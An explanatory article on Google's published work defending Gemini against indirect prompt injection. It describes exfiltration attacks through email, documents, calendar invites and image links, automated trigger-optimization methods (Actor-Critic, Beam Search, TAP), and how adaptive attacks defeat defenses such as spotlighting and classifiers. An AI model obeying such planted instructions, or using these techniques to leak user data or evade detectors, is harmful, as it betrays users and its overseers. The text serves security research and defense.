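# Google's published defenses of Gemini against indirect prompt injection

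## What is indirect prompt injection, and why is Gemini exposed to it?

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in data an AI model retrieves while serving a user, such as an email, a shared document, a calendar invitation or a web page. When the user asks for something ordinary, such as a summary, the model reads the planted text along with everything else and may carry out the attacker's instruction with the user's own access rights. Gemini, Google's family of large language models, is exposed because Google has built it into products that handle such material, including Gmail, Docs, Calendar and the Chrome browser. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026), writing for Google's generative-AI security team, called indirect prompt injection "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

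### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model takes in a single sequence of text, its prompt. For an assistant like Gemini, the prompt combines the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, the user's latest request and whatever the model's tools have fetched. Conventional software can keep commands separate from data because programmers put them in different places and a fixed rule keeps them there, but a language model has no such rule. Developers can mark where a tool's output begins and ends and train the model to give less weight to the text inside the marks, but this only teaches the model a tendency, which sometimes fails.

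*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025), a white paper from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed technical account of Google's work on the problem. Shi, Lin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the fact that current models do not perfectly distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted data. They conclude from the academic literature that training alone cannot fully remove it. More capable models are not necessarily more secure, because a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better, and some of the more capable models were easier to attack. A weak model may resist an attack only because it cannot carry out complicated instructions, so its resistance does not show that it is secure.

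In a direct prompt injection, the user types the malicious input, as in a jailbreak, where a user tries to get a model past its safety rules to produce, say, hateful text. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker may never open the product. The difference matters for defense because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a model that never produces forbidden content could still obey a planted instruction, since the instruction looks legitimate to it. Forwarding an email, for example, breaks no content policy, but it is harmful when the request comes from an attacker.

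### One email, step by step

Shi and colleagues illustrate the attack with a user who regularly asks Gemini to summarize and categorize unread email. An attacker who knows this sends the user a message containing a trigger, the full text an attacker plants to change what the model does.

Gemini reads a mailbox by writing a function call, a short structured request that names a tool and its inputs. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the prompt. To answer the user's request, Gemini first writes a call that fetches the recent messages, including the attacker's. The prompt then contains the request, the user's private mail and the trigger, and Gemini generates its next output from all of it. It writes a summary unless the trigger works, in which case it writes a call that sends the private mail to the attacker's address, and the software runs that call like any other.

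Shi and colleagues write the decisive step as

*y* = *M*(combine(*x*<sub>user</sub>, *d*<sub>priv</sub>, *x*<sub>adv</sub>)),

where *M* is the model, *x*<sub>user</sub> the user's request, *d*<sub>priv</sub> the private data, *x*<sub>adv</sub> the trigger and *y* the output. The attack succeeds if *y* contains the function call that the attacker wanted, with the private data inside it. The attacker controls only *x*<sub>adv</sub> and has to write it without having seen *d*<sub>priv</sub>, so a useful trigger must work on whatever mail happens to be there. A trigger that manages this is also the most worrying kind, since an attacker can send the same text cheaply to a great many people.

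The theft depends on three conditions: Gemini reads text from an outsider, it has access to private data, and it has some way to act or to send data out. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, called this combination one of the most common and worrying attack patterns in his comments on Google's first post on the subject. The leak cannot happen if any condition is missing, so several of the protections around Gemini restrict what it can do after it has read something untrusted. Security writers call the last step, getting private data out to the attacker, exfiltration, and it need not involve email.

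Some attacks don't need private data. Shi and colleagues also test triggers that make a model carry out financial transactions. Martin and Yeung (2024), in *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*, showed that outsiders could distort the assistant's answers by sending emails and documents. For that attack, the attacker needs only the planted text and a user who believes Gemini's answers.

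### The first demonstrations, in 2023

Security researchers worked out most of this in the months after the first chatbots gained access to the web. Earlier work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) dropped that assumption, introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection, and compared a model processing retrieved text to a computer running arbitrary code.

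They described several ways to deliver a trigger. An attacker can leave it on a web page and push the page up the search rankings, send it by email, or trick users into pasting it into a chat themselves. A short first instruction can also make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere, and a picture can contain text hidden from human readers. The possible harms they listed include data theft, fraud and false summaries. They also foresaw a kind of computer worm, in which an assistant that both reads and sends email passes the injection on to new victims.

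Greshake and colleagues tried their attacks on code-completion tools, applications they had built themselves, and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. When Bing Chat read a page through the sidebar of Microsoft's browser, instructions on the page that the user couldn't see affected its answers. They also observed that an attacker might only need to state a goal and let the model work out the steps. Their demonstrations showed that the attack was possible on real products but didn't measure how often it worked.

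Google's assistant, then called Bard, proved vulnerable that autumn, just after Google added extensions that let it read a user's Drive, Docs and Gmail. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes the attack. The attacker shares a Google Doc that contains a trigger. When the victim brings the document into a chat, Bard writes an image link whose address contains text from the conversation. The browser loads the image without a click, which sends the text to the attacker's server.

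Google restricted where Bard's page could load images from with a browser rule called a content security policy, but the policy allowed a broad range of Google's own domains. Rehberger found that Apps Script, a Google service for running small user-written programs, runs on one of them and could record the incoming text. He reported the flaw on 19 September 2023, and Google confirmed a fix on 19 October. The content security policy had not changed and images still appeared, so he supposed that Google had begun to filter data out of the link addresses.

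Bard's ability to display images was enough for such an attack, even without a tool for sending anything. Willison (2023) considered these attacks inevitable in any system that combines private data with untrusted input, and combining the two is close to the purpose of a personal assistant.

### Where Gemini meets untrusted text

Google renamed Bard as Gemini in 2024 and has since expanded what it can read and do. Email remains the easiest route for an attacker, because anyone who knows an address can write to it. In the scenarios Shi and colleagues tested, the model can both retrieve and send messages. Using a document takes only a little more effort, since an attacker can share a file with a stranger, and the file's text enters the prompt when the user asks Gemini to search or summarize.

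Calendar invitations can expose Gemini to an attacker's text before the user responds to them. Captain (2026), in *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk*, explains that Google Calendar often adds an invitation to the schedule as soon as it arrives. Gemini then reads the invitation's text fields when the user asks about the day's appointments. Gemini can also write to the calendar. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) covers a flaw, since fixed, in which Gemini created a new event and put a summary of the user's private meetings in its description, which the attacker could read in many companies. Gemini can delete events too, and Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) uses this as its example of a risky operation.

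When an agent browses the web, it reads text written by people the user does not know. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls indirect prompt injection the main new threat to all browsers in which an AI agent acts for the user. An attacker can plant text on a malicious site, in third-party content embedded in an honest site, or in a customer review. Search results carry the same risk because they include text from pages the user has not chosen. The potential harm grows with what the agent can do, and according to Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works*, Gemini can now browse websites, run code and work across a user's files.

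Other sources are less obvious. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*, reported that injection works through notifications on Android phones, so a message in an app that Google does not run can still reach Gemini. Server logs are another source, because they record text that strangers send to a machine, and Gemini Cloud Assist, a helper for administrators of Google's cloud, summarizes them.

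Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) describes the official connections through which outside AI agents reach Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Calendar, Chat and Tasks. These connections require the user's confirmation before an agent sends an email, changes who can see a Drive file, or makes bulk edits, which suggests that these are among the actions Google worries about most. Each could do lasting damage in a single step, and sending an email or sharing a file could also leak data.

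There is less evidence that criminals already exploit these weaknesses than that researchers can. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for planted instructions on the public web. It used snapshots from Common Crawl, an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Google's teams looked for typical phrases, had Gemini classify the hits, and checked the results by hand. Most of the raw hits were articles about prompt injection. The real injections were mostly pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, and instructions meant to keep AI systems away. A few were meant to steal data, and some contained commands to delete the files on a reader's machine, but Google found little sophistication in any of them.

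The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not report the number of pages behind that rise, so its significance is hard to tell. The archive also leaves out most social media and cannot contain private mailboxes or calendars, where an attacker would go to reach a particular person.

### How testers measure an attack

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which an attack achieves its defined goal. The rate is meaningful only if that goal is strictly defined. In their email scenario, Shi and colleagues count an attack as successful only when Gemini correctly issues the function call containing the attacker's address and the private information. Text that only resembles such a call does not count.

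A non-adaptive test uses attacks that are not tailored to the defense being tested, such as a fixed set of triggers that worked on an earlier model. It is easy to repeat and shows whether a defense stops known attacks.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimizes triggers against the defense, usually with a program that proposes candidates, scores them and refines the promising ones. Adaptive attacks are a better guide than fixed ones to the abilities of a determined attacker, who can look at a failure and try again.

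The two kinds of test can give very different impressions of the same model. Shi and colleagues tested 1,799 prompts containing triggers they had optimized against Gemini 2.0. On Gemini 2.0, 92% of them succeeded, compared with 18% on Gemini 2.5. After running adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5, they concluded that the 18% figure alone would have led them to overestimate its robustness.

### Google's main publications

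Google's general guidance on securing AI, the Secure AI Framework, dates from 2023. Its main publications on indirect prompt injection begin in 2025:

- **29 January 2025:** Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* introduces the company's tools for measuring the risk.
- **20 May 2025:** Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) presents the white paper by Shi and colleagues to a general audience, with the concession that no model is completely immune.
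- **13 June 2025:** Google sets out the layers of protection around Gemini in Workspace, its suite of office software, and in the Gemini app.
- **8 December 2025:** Parker explains the security design for agents in Chrome.
- **2 April 2026:** Gavish describes how Google finds new attacks and updates the Workspace defenses against them.
- **23 April 2026:** Google reports its search of the public web for planted instructions.
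- **November 2026:** Google offers developers a preview of a check that compares an agent's proposed action with the user's request, the subject of Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026). In the same month it announces the new rules for agents that connect to Workspace.
- **Undated, online by November 2026:** Google describes the protections around Gemini as an agent that carries out tasks in many steps.

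## How does Google test whether an injection works on Gemini?

Google tests Gemini with programs that write triggers, try them on the model and rewrite them until one works. This is automated red teaming, or attacking one's own system with software rather than human testers. Google DeepMind built these programs partly because searching for weaknesses by hand is slow, especially when models change quickly. Shi and colleagues run the attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini, so they can also compare versions.

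### What the attacker controls, knows and sees

The tests assume an attacker who can put text where Gemini will read it but cannot change the user's request. The attacker may know roughly what the user tends to ask for, which functions Gemini is likely to call in response, and what types of data it will fetch, but does not know the private data itself.

Shi and colleagues are not quite consistent about how much the attacker knows of the user's request. In one passage they write that the attacker may know it, and in another that the attacker knows nothing of the user's previous exchanges with the model, which they count as part of the request. The two passages are compatible if the attacker can guess the latest request (a summary of unread email, say) but has not seen the earlier conversation.

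The attacker writes the trigger with one of two levels of access to Gemini. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's final output. With gray-box access, the attacker also sees, or can estimate, the probabilities behind that output. Ordinary customers would not normally see those probabilities, but Shi and colleagues, citing Labunets and colleagues (2025), still consider gray-box access realistic because outsiders can often approximate the probabilities indirectly.

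### One trigger for every user

The attacker wants a single text that works on whoever receives it. Shi and colleagues define this ideal trigger as

*x*<sup>∗</sup><sub>adv</sub> = argmax E[ *A*( *M*(combine(*x*<sub>user</sub>, *d*<sub>priv</sub>, *x*<sub>adv</sub>)), *d*<sub>priv</sub> ) ].

The inner part is the model's output, which depends on the user's request, the private data and the trigger. *A* is the autorater, a function that returns 1 if the output contains the attacker's function call, with the private data inside it and in the correct format, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over all the requests and private data that the attacker might encounter, and argmax picks the trigger that makes this average largest.

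Because *A* is always 1 or 0, its average is the share of cases in which the trigger works, so the attacker directly maximizes the attack success rate. A trigger written around one person's passport number would score close to zero because it would fail on everyone else.

The autorater counts an attack as failed if Gemini obeys the planted instruction but sends an incomplete secret. Any success rate Google reports can therefore leave out cases in which Gemini was fooled but made a mistake. The advantage of this strict rule is that when an attack counts as successful, private data clearly got out.

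### Searching without knowing the secrets

Nobody can calculate the ideal trigger because nobody knows the full range of real requests and secrets. Shi and colleagues instead have the attacker practice on *N* invented cases, each with a fictional conversation and a fictional secret. The attacker looks for the trigger with the lowest loss, which measures how badly a trigger does on those cases.

With black-box access, the loss is the share of failures:

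*L* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (1 − *A*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *A*<sub>*i*</sub> is the autorater's verdict on case *i*. With gray-box access, the attacker can use the probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub> that the attack succeeds on case *i*:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*<sub>*i*</sub>.

The gray-box loss is more useful to a search program because it can show improvements that the black-box loss misses. Suppose a small change to a trigger raises its chance of success from one in a million to one in a thousand. An attacker who tries each version a few dozen times will almost certainly see only failures, so the black-box loss stays at 1. The gray-box loss falls from 13.8 to 6.9, so the program keeps the change.

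The probabilities only guide the search. Whichever loss the attacker uses, Shi and colleagues judge the finished trigger by the autorater's verdicts on cases that were not used to make it.

### The four attack generators

In January 2025, Google described three programs that carry out this search. It wanted them to be as strong as possible, since a weak attack that fails reveals little about how vulnerable a model is. It also considered the task harder than an ordinary jailbreak, because the trigger has to extract whatever secret a conversation contains.

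Actor-Critic uses a second language model, which the attacker controls, to write triggers. The program passes each trigger to Gemini and gets back a probability that the attack would succeed. The attacking model uses this score to revise the trigger, and the cycle repeats until it finds one that works. The method depends on a good score, and Shi and colleagues devote an appendix to the difficulty of getting one.

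Beam Search starts with a plain request that Gemini email the user's private information to the attacker, and it needs no second model to write the text. If Gemini does not comply, the program adds random tokens (short pieces of text that a language model processes) to the end of the request and measures again how likely Gemini is to comply. It keeps the tokens if the probability has risen, and otherwise removes them and tries others. The finished trigger can therefore be an ordinary sentence followed by nonsense that makes Gemini more likely to comply.

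Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) designed TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) for jailbreaks, which make a model break its safety policies, for example by producing hate speech. An attacking model writes several variations of a prompt. The program tries them, prunes the weak ones, and has the attacking model write new variations of the rest, so the prompts branch like a tree.

The original method uses a language model to score the target's answers and decide which branches to cut. Shi and colleagues instead use edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one piece of text into another. This works because a data theft has one correct output, whereas whether an answer is hateful is a matter of judgment. The attacker can write out the correct output in advance for every practice case because the secrets in those cases are invented. Edit distance then measures how close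 a failed attempt came, without the expense and inconsistency of scoring with a second model.

Actor-Critic and Beam Search need output probabilities, so they require gray-box access. TAP needs only the text that Gemini produces, so more people can use it. A high success rate for TAP is therefore more worrying than the same rate for either of the others.

Shi and colleagues add a fourth generator, Linear Generation, to the three Google described in January. Those three are more useful for tracking Gemini over time, because Google used them again in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on the next generation of models.

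### The test cases and the reported rate

Google's January post describes a test case in which an AI agent can read and send email for a user. The agent receives an invented conversation in which the user mentions something private, such as a passport or social security number. The conversation ends with a request to summarize the latest email, which the attacker wrote. If the agent only summarizes the email, the attack has failed.

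Shi and colleagues expanded this into a larger set by generating 2,000 synthetic prompts for each scenario, with conversations of up to 10 turns. The scenarios involve email and calendar functions and three kinds of secret, including password reset tokens, which are codes that let someone who has forgotten a password choose a new one.

Each search produces many triggers, and Shi and colleagues report the success rate of the best one on a test set of 500 cases, using conversations that were not part of the search. They report the best trigger because an attacker who has found a good one has no reason to send the others, so an average over all of them would make Gemini look safer than it is. They use new conversations because a trigger could otherwise score well by fitting the ones used in the search, yet fail on a stranger's mailbox.

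With 500 cases, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. That margin accounts only for the choice of conversations. The rate also depends on whether the search happens to find an unusually good trigger, which can raise it by a lot. If the search misses that trigger, the model can look robust. A small difference between two models, or between two attacks on the same model, is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

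The rate also describes a single attempt on each user, while a real attacker can send more than one email. Shi and colleagues looked at a related problem with a simple test in the style of Best-of-N, an attack that tries many small variations of one prompt in the hope that one works. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 would succeed about 63% of the time. Variations of the same text are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real gain would probably be smaller, but a success rate that looks negligible for one attempt can still be a serious risk over many.

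Willison made a similar objection when Google's January post came out. He thought the tests were meant to improve a filter that detects injections, and argued that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is practically worthless because attackers will look for the remaining 1% and need to succeed only once. He seems to have misread part of the method. In Google's description, the score that guides Actor-Critic comes from the system under attack and estimates whether the theft would work, so Actor-Critic is not trying to get past a separate filter. But his objection also applies to a model that resists 99% of triggers.

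### Results on Gemini 2.0 without defenses

Gemini 2.0 Flash was easy to attack when tested without added defenses. Shi and colleagues put the cost of an attack at under $10, which would be no obstacle even if the trigger worked on only one person. A universal trigger spreads that cost over everyone who receives it, so with 10,000 recipients it comes to less than a tenth of a cent each.

Shi and colleagues report in a table that TAP succeeded in 100% of cases against password reset tokens when the attack used plain-text email. This contradicts their statement that all the attacks struggle with these tokens, though the statement may be true of most of the combinations they tried. An attacker would choose TAP with plain-text email, since TAP needs no probabilities and anyone can send a plain email.

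A stolen token can do more immediate damage than a stolen passport number, because whoever holds it may be able to take over the account. Someone who read only the text would think that Gemini 2.0 Flash protected these tokens fairly well. If the table's 100% means that the trigger succeeded in all 500 cases, it probably fails in less than 1% of similar conversations.

These figures are the baseline for Google's later work because they show how Gemini 2.0 responded to attacks with only its ordinary training to protect it. Google tested both its added defenses and the further training of Gemini 2.5 against the same kind of attack.

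### What the tests leave out

Shi and colleagues attack the model directly, in a controlled environment. The Gemini that people use has additional protections, which change how often these attacks succeed. The tests therefore measure how much those protections have to stop, and a 100% success rate against the model alone does not mean that the same email would have worked on every Gmail user.

They also assume that Gemini always retrieves the trigger, though the attacker's email might land in the spam folder or the user might never ask about it. This makes the rates higher than an attacker would see, but it is sensible for comparing models, since otherwise the results would depend on how well a particular product searches a mailbox.

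Other limits could instead make the tests understate the risk. The attack needs Gemini to make only one extra function call, so the tests do not cover attacks that take several steps, such as finding a file, changing who can see it and then sending the link. The tests also use only text, although Greshake and colleagues had pointed out in 2023 that images can carry hidden instructions. An agent that handles long tasks and reads images may have weaknesses that these tests cannot find.

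The invented conversations are another reason for doubt. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that real secrets come in too many forms to list, so they use a stand-in for real data. A trigger that works on short, clearly labeled secrets might do worse or just as well in a real mailbox with years of clutter. The test set cannot show which, because it comes from the same artificial source as the practice cases.

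### Testing the product as well as the model

Google also gave outside groups several weeks of black-box access to an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Preview 05-06, for testing. The groups chose their own methods and could turn the adjustable safety filters down or off. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the testers working on indirect prompt injection looked for weaknesses in function calls and for subject areas in which attackers could hijack the model more often. Google did not say which areas they found or how often the attacks succeeded. The groups did not test the smaller Flash models or the final version of 2.5 Pro.

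For Workspace, Gavish describes tests of the product with its protections in place. The attacks come from specialist teams who act them out on realistic user profiles, automated red teaming, researchers who report flaws for a reward, and published attacks. Google's security staff reproduce each one, check whether it is new, classify it by technique and effect, and assign someone to deal with it. A tool called Simula then generates variations of it, some for training the defenses and some for testing them.

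To measure a defense, Google runs these attacks against applications such as Gmail and Docs twice, once with the defense on and once with it off. The difference shows how much the defense helps in a real product, which Shi and colleagues' test of the bare model cannot show. The comparison is limited because the attacks are variations on ones Google already knows. Gavish does not mention optimizing them against the defense being tested, and in that respect the comparison is closer to a non-adaptive test than an adaptive one.

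Google used human attackers again before it launched Gemini as an agent that can browse the web and run code. Its teams hid injections in shared documents, emails and web pages, and tried to make Gemini leak private data through the browser, skip asking the user for confirmation, reveal its standing instructions or misuse the isolated computer where it runs code. Google now turns their findings into automated tests that run continuously as the models and tools change. Neither Google's account of this work nor Gavish's gives a success rate for the attacks, so outsiders cannot tell how much the protections around the model reduce its vulnerability.

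## Why did defenses that passed a fixed test fail against an adapting attacker?

Shi and colleagues tested whether eight defenses, added one at a time, could protect Gemini 2.0 without retraining it. They attacked each defense first with triggers optimized against the undefended model, and then adaptively, by rerunning their search programs with the defense in place. The non-adaptive test made many defenses look better than they were, because its triggers had not been optimized against them.

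### The eight defenses

Four of the defenses change the prompt so that Gemini is less likely to obey a trigger:

- In-context learning adds a description of indirect prompt injection before the retrieved data, along with examples of attacks.
- Spotlighting inserts a special token at short, regular intervals throughout the retrieved text and tells Gemini not to trust instructions that appear between those tokens.
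- Paraphrasing has another model rewrite the retrieved text before Gemini reads it, since a trigger that depends on exact wording may not survive.
- The Warning defense places an instruction after the retrieved data, telling Gemini not to reveal the user's private information.

The other four try to detect an attack:

- The perplexity filter measures how improbable the retrieved text is according to a language model and flags anything above a threshold. Ordinary prose scores low and strings of random tokens score high.
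- Self-reflection asks Gemini itself whether the retrieved text and its own draft response amount to a prompt injection.
- The retrieved-data classifier puts a similar question to a separate model, which reads the untrusted data and the response.
- The user instruction classifier is also a separate model, but it receives only the user's request and the response. It judges whether the response makes sense for that request, without the untrusted data.

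With these four, an attack counts as successful only if Gemini obeys the trigger and the defense fails to flag it.

### Results of the two tests

Testing eight defenses takes a lot of computation, so Shi and colleagues used a single scenario. The attacker plants a plain-text trigger in a calendar event, and the attack succeeds if Gemini writes the user's passport number into the event's description. With no defense, the Actor-Critic attack succeeded in 96.8% of cases, Beam Search in 98.6% and TAP in 100%.

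The table gives attack success rates in percent, with the non-adaptive rate before the arrow and the adaptive rate after it. The last column is the highest of the six, because an attacker can try both kinds of trigger and keep whichever works better.

| Defense | Actor-Critic | Beam Search | TAP | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 46.2 → 59.8 | 34.4 → 66.6 | 67.6 → 98.4 | 98.4 |
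| Spotlighting | 18.0 → 82.4 | 13.0 → 64.8 | 75.2 → 82.2 | 82.4 |
| Paraphrasing | 53.0 → 31.2 | 17.6 → 4.8 | 77.4 → 95.2 | 95.2 |
| Warning | 5.8 → 8.4 | 0.2 → 0.0 | 1.2 → 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Perplexity filter | 65.4 → 75.0 | 97.8 → 68.0 | 99.8 → 62.4 | 99.8 |
| Self-reflection | 44.2 → 54.6 | 21.2 → 66.2 | 18.0 → 26.0 | 66.2 |
| Retrieved-data classifier | 68.2 → 5.0 | 0.4 → 14.8 | 37.6 → 10.8 | 68.2 |
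| User instruction classifier | 0.2 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.4 → 3.0 | 3.0 |

Even in the non-adaptive test, only Warning and the user instruction classifier did well against all three attacks. Most of the other defenses looked good against one or two. For example, someone who tested spotlighting with Beam Search alone would have reported an attack success rate of 13% and missed TAP's 75%.

The effect of adaptation is also clearest with spotlighting, where Actor-Critic's success rate rose from 18.0% to 82.4%, or from 90 of the 500 test conversations to 412. From earlier experiments on Gemini 1.5, Shi and colleagues concluded that spotlighting works mainly by breaking up the tokens of a trigger, so that Gemini is less likely to read it as an instruction. A trigger optimized against the bare model has only ever worked with its tokens together. When the search runs with spotlighting's extra tokens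 in place, it keeps only the triggers that still work after being broken up, and the defense loses most of its effect. The best adaptive trigger also took fewer queries to Gemini, 3,640 against 31,720 for the best non-adaptive one.

In-context learning did little against TAP in either test. TAP's success rate rose from 67.6% in the fixed test to 98.4% when the attack adapted to the defense, close to the 100% it reached with no defense. One likely weakness is that the examples come before the retrieved data, so the attacker's text is the more recent instruction. An experiment on Gemini 1.5 Flash supports this: the Actor-Critic attack succeeded 98.2% of the time when a description of prompt injection came at the start of the prompt, but 63.4% when the description came after the email.

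The Warning defense does come after the retrieved data, and it held up much better. TAP's success rate rose from 1.2% to 10.8%, or from 6 conversations to 54. That is still far below the 100% it reached with no defense, but about one conversation in nine would leak.

### When the adaptive attack did worse

An attacker who knows about a defense should never do worse than one who does not, because the informed attacker can always reuse the old triggers. Yet the adaptive attack did worse than the non-adaptive one in eight of the 24 combinations of defense and attack. In two of those eight, the difference was a single conversation out of 500, but the other six gaps are large. Against the retrieved-data classifier, for example, Actor-Critic's success rate was 68.2% without adaptation and 5.0% with it, even though finding its best adaptive trigger took more than 115,000 queries.

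Shi and colleagues suspect something like gradient obfuscation, a problem known from research on image classifiers. An attacker usually fools an image classifier by calculating a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the model's error fastest. Some defenses make the gradient noisy or useless, so the attacker's program gets stuck and the classifier looks robust, but other methods can still find images that fool it.

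The three attacks on Gemini do not calculate gradients, but each one follows a score, which a defense can make less useful just as it can a gradient. For example, if another model paraphrases a Beam Search trigger, the random tokens may disappear before Gemini reads them, so the score does little to show which ones to keep. That would fit Beam Search's fall from 17.6% to 4.8% against paraphrasing, though no experiment isolates the cause, and chance in the search may also have contributed.

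A low success rate for adaptive attacks can mislead a tester as much as a low rate for non-adaptive ones. The retrieved-data classifier's worst rate in the adaptive tests was 14.8%, but an old Actor-Critic trigger got past it 68.2% of the time. Researchers who study image classifiers have made similar mistakes. Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past 13 published defenses whose designers had already tried to test them adaptively.

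### Why the user instruction classifier held

The user instruction classifier's worst result was 3.0%, against adaptive TAP. Its main advantage is that it receives none of the attacker's text except what Gemini copies into its response. The retrieved-data classifier reads the trigger itself, so an attacker can try to manipulate both that classifier and Gemini with the same trigger. To fool the user instruction classifier, an attacker would need a trigger that makes Gemini write a function call whose contents mislead the classifier. Shi and colleagues consider this possible and suggest redacting or paraphrasing the call before the classifier reads it.

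The test also suited this defense. The user always asks for a summary of a meeting invitation, and the attack always needs Gemini to change the event, so a classifier can detect the mismatch without knowing anything about the invitation. It would have a harder time if the user had asked Gemini to forward work emails to another account and a trigger changed only the destination, because the call would still look like what the user asked for.

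Shi and colleagues suspect that Warning and the classifiers fit this simple setting too closely. Warning forbids the kind of leak that every attack here attempts, so its result gives little reason to expect protection against a trigger that deletes a meeting or makes a payment. An attack spread over several calls could be harder for the classifiers to detect, since each call might look reasonable by itself.

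### The cost to ordinary use

A defense that spoils ordinary answers is unlikely to reach a product, so Shi and colleagues also measured side effects, using early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro. They had Gemini summarize 1,000 spam emails without triggers, using 10 different prompts for each email, and an automated rater scored the 10,000 summaries for quality. For the detectors, the researchers counted how often a harmless email raised an alarm.

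Three of the defenses that change the prompt had almost no effect on the quality of summaries. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.287 without a defense, 0.283 with in-context learning, 0.287 with spotlighting and 0.305 with paraphrasing. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.08. However, a summary can score well even if some detail is lost, and Shi and colleagues expect paraphrasing to reduce quality more when the details of a long or complicated text matter. Paraphrasing also adds a delay, because Gemini can't start until the rewriting is finished.

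The in-context material worked best when it came after the email, but that position also produced the worst summaries. A single example there cut Actor-Critic's success rate on Flash to 19.8%. The quality score fell from 0.29 to 0.20 and then 0.12 in the settings that put the material after the email.

With Spotlighting, Flash also returned an empty response 67.8% of the time when an email contained an Actor-Critic trigger, compared with 7.8% without the defense. An empty response keeps the user's data safe, but the user doesn't get a summary. Empty responses to harmless email did not become noticeably more common.

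Among the detectors, the retrieved-data classifier raised false alarms on 82.1% of the harmless examples with Flash and 31.1% with Pro. Either rate would make a mail assistant unusable. The classifier was ShieldGemma, a Google model for detecting content that breaks safety policies, and Shi and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the overlap between that kind of content and spam. Self-reflection had no false alarms on Flash and 2% on Pro. Shi and colleagues set the perplexity filter's threshold to allow a 1% false-alarm rate, which they consider high.

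Those experiments did not include Warning or the user instruction classifier, the two defenses that did best against the attacks, so their effect on ordinary use has not been measured. Both could plausibly interfere with it. A user may want Gemini to give a passport number to a travel agent, which the Warning defense instructs it not to do, and the classifier may block a legitimate call that only looks unrelated to the request.

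Some of the Gemini 1.5 results also differ sharply from those on Gemini 2.0. With spotlighting, all three non-adaptive attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash, but non-adaptive TAP succeeded 75.2% of the time on Gemini 2.0. The earlier tests used email and the later ones a calendar, so the difference may not come from the model alone. Shi and colleagues still conclude that each new model needs fresh tests.

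### Detecting an attack from the model's attention

Another way to detect an injection is to look inside the model. As a language model writes, it uses a mechanism called attention to weight each earlier part of the prompt. The attention tracker (Hung and colleagues, 2024) is based on the idea that a planted instruction shifts attention away from its usual pattern and that software can measure the shift.

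Running the tracker on Gemini would have cost too much, so Shi and colleagues tried it on Gemma-2-9B-IT, one of Google's smaller models. With a threshold set to catch more attacks, it detected 87% of Beam Search attacks and 69% of Actor-Critic attacks, with a false positive rate of 10%. A stricter threshold reduced false positives, but the tracker then struggled to detect Actor-Critic attacks, perhaps because their natural-language triggers disturb attention less than strings of random tokens do.

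ShieldGemma did better in this experiment, with high detection rates and no false positives. It had raised many false alarms with Gemini 1.5, but the harmless examples in that test were spam, while here they were authentic emails. The false positive rate therefore depends heavily on which emails the testers choose, and neither set necessarily resembles a particular person's inbox.

The tracker's results come from attacks that did not try to evade it, so its performance against an adaptive attacker is unknown. Shi and colleagues see more promise in the wider idea of tracking which instruction a model is following. They suspect that models have something like a processor's instruction pointer, which records the command the machine is carrying out. If researchers could find it, software might detect when a model starts to follow an instruction from the wrong source.

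### "The Attacker Moves Second"

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues) reported adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original publications had reported attack success rates near zero. Six of the paper's 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and seven had also worked on the Gemini white paper.

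They chose an attack to suit each defense. Some attacks used gradients or reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model learns from its own successes. They most often used a search program similar to TAP, with a second model scoring each attempt from 1 to 10. They tried it on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an AI agent uses simulated email, calendar and chat tools.

The table gives results for seven defenses with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The fixed attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still completed.

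| Defense | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

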